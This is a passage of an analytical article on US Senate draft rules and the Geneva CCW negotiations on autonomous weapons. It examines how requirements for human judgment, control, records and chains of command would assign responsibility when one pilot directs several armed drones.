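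The Senate draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it would make the Pentagon "ensure personnel exercise" that judgment, whereas the directive requires that the design allow them to exercise it. A drone whose operator could have exercised judgment but was too busy might satisfy the directive, but it would be harder to argue that it satisfied the Senate draft.

The draft also spells out what the weapons must have. According to the Arms Control Association, they would need:

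- supervision by human operators, who must receive adequate data to monitor the weapon
- a way to intervene or to stop it
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

These requirements would help establish who was responsible for a strike. The records could show whether the pilot had any reason to doubt a target. Manual control seems less practical from a single-seat fighter, because the pilot can't fly a second jet from a tablet while flying the first. The task would probably fall to the ground operator, who could fly one drone manually but could hardly control eight that way at once.

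The committee would also set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. A proposed two-thirds cut to the office's budget might make that difficult.

The draft is vaguer about responsibility itself. It requires weapons to enable "commanders and operators to exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". That could include everyone from the F-22 pilot to a general, and the word "ultimate" doesn't make clear which of them is responsible. It is also odd to expect a weapon's design to provide responsibility. Engineers can give people information, time and a way to stop the weapon, and then it may be fair to hold those people responsible.

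None of these rules were law by early December 2026. Congress was still working on the defence bill, as The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), and could still change or drop them.

The committee also wants a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, with responsibility for training and doctrine. The Pentagon is already trying to create one. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating the first head of an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should start work by 1 October 2027. A single commander in charge of training and doctrine could be a good person to answer for how many drones each operator is assigned. But the mission described in the memo is mostly to build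 unmanned forces quickly and cheaply, and that commander could easily treat a higher ratio of drones to operators simply as a way to use fewer pilots.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as landmines. On 21 November 2026, they agreed that a group of government experts would draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they put off deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

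Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had asked for negotiations on binding rules. Reuters (2026) reported that about 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. The Brazilian ambassador complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

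The experts can build on a set of elements for a possible instrument, which their predecessors agreed on 4 September 2026 after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The elements include a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures on responsibility and accountability. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this a "monumental result", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

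Much of the argument has been about the wording on control. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September, this draft wording had become "control and human judgment", which leaves "control" without an adjective, so someone could argue that control by software is enough. Human Rights Watch (2026) had counted the draft's paragraph on human control and judgment among the key elements that states should keep. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

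The countries that accepted these words don't agree on what they mean.

- Turkey said that they set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control, a United Nations transcript shows.
- Russia considers human control important but wants each state to decide what form it takes.
- In 2025 the United States objected that "human control" was a new term that the laws of war do not require, and that states interpret it differently. It preferred to list specific measures, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.
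- The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

The American objection is partly right. Delegations could spend two more years debating the adjective without deciding whether a pilot may direct eight armed drones. A list of measures would be more useful, but only if states had to follow it, and the United States resists that requirement.

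ICRC (2026) supported two paragraphs in the July draft. One would require autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The other would ban weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. That ban could restrict the order to guard an area for twenty minutes if the pilot had no good idea of what the drones might attack there.

The December 2025 draft would have states operate these weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control", with a human assessing the legal obligations. It also ruled out transferring responsibility to machines. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed this in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) and added that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control.

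Ruling out the machine is worthwhile because commanders and manufacturers might otherwise try to blame it. But investigators must still decide which members of the chain of command deserve blame, which was the difficulty at Uruzgan and Kabul. In den Bosch told Reuters in March 2026 that some states want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability, since existing law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines, as ThePrint reported. That law does not specify whether the responsible individual is the F-22 pilot, the ground operator or the officer who decided that one pilot could manage eight drones.

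The experts could add a rule much like the one for a pilot in command. Before each mission, a state would have to name who answers for each armed drone at every moment, including during a handover and after the fighter is lost. Governments could adopt this in a treaty or a voluntary code without first agreeing on what "control" means. The rule would mostly provide someone to blame unless governments also required that the person have enough time and information to make the decisions.
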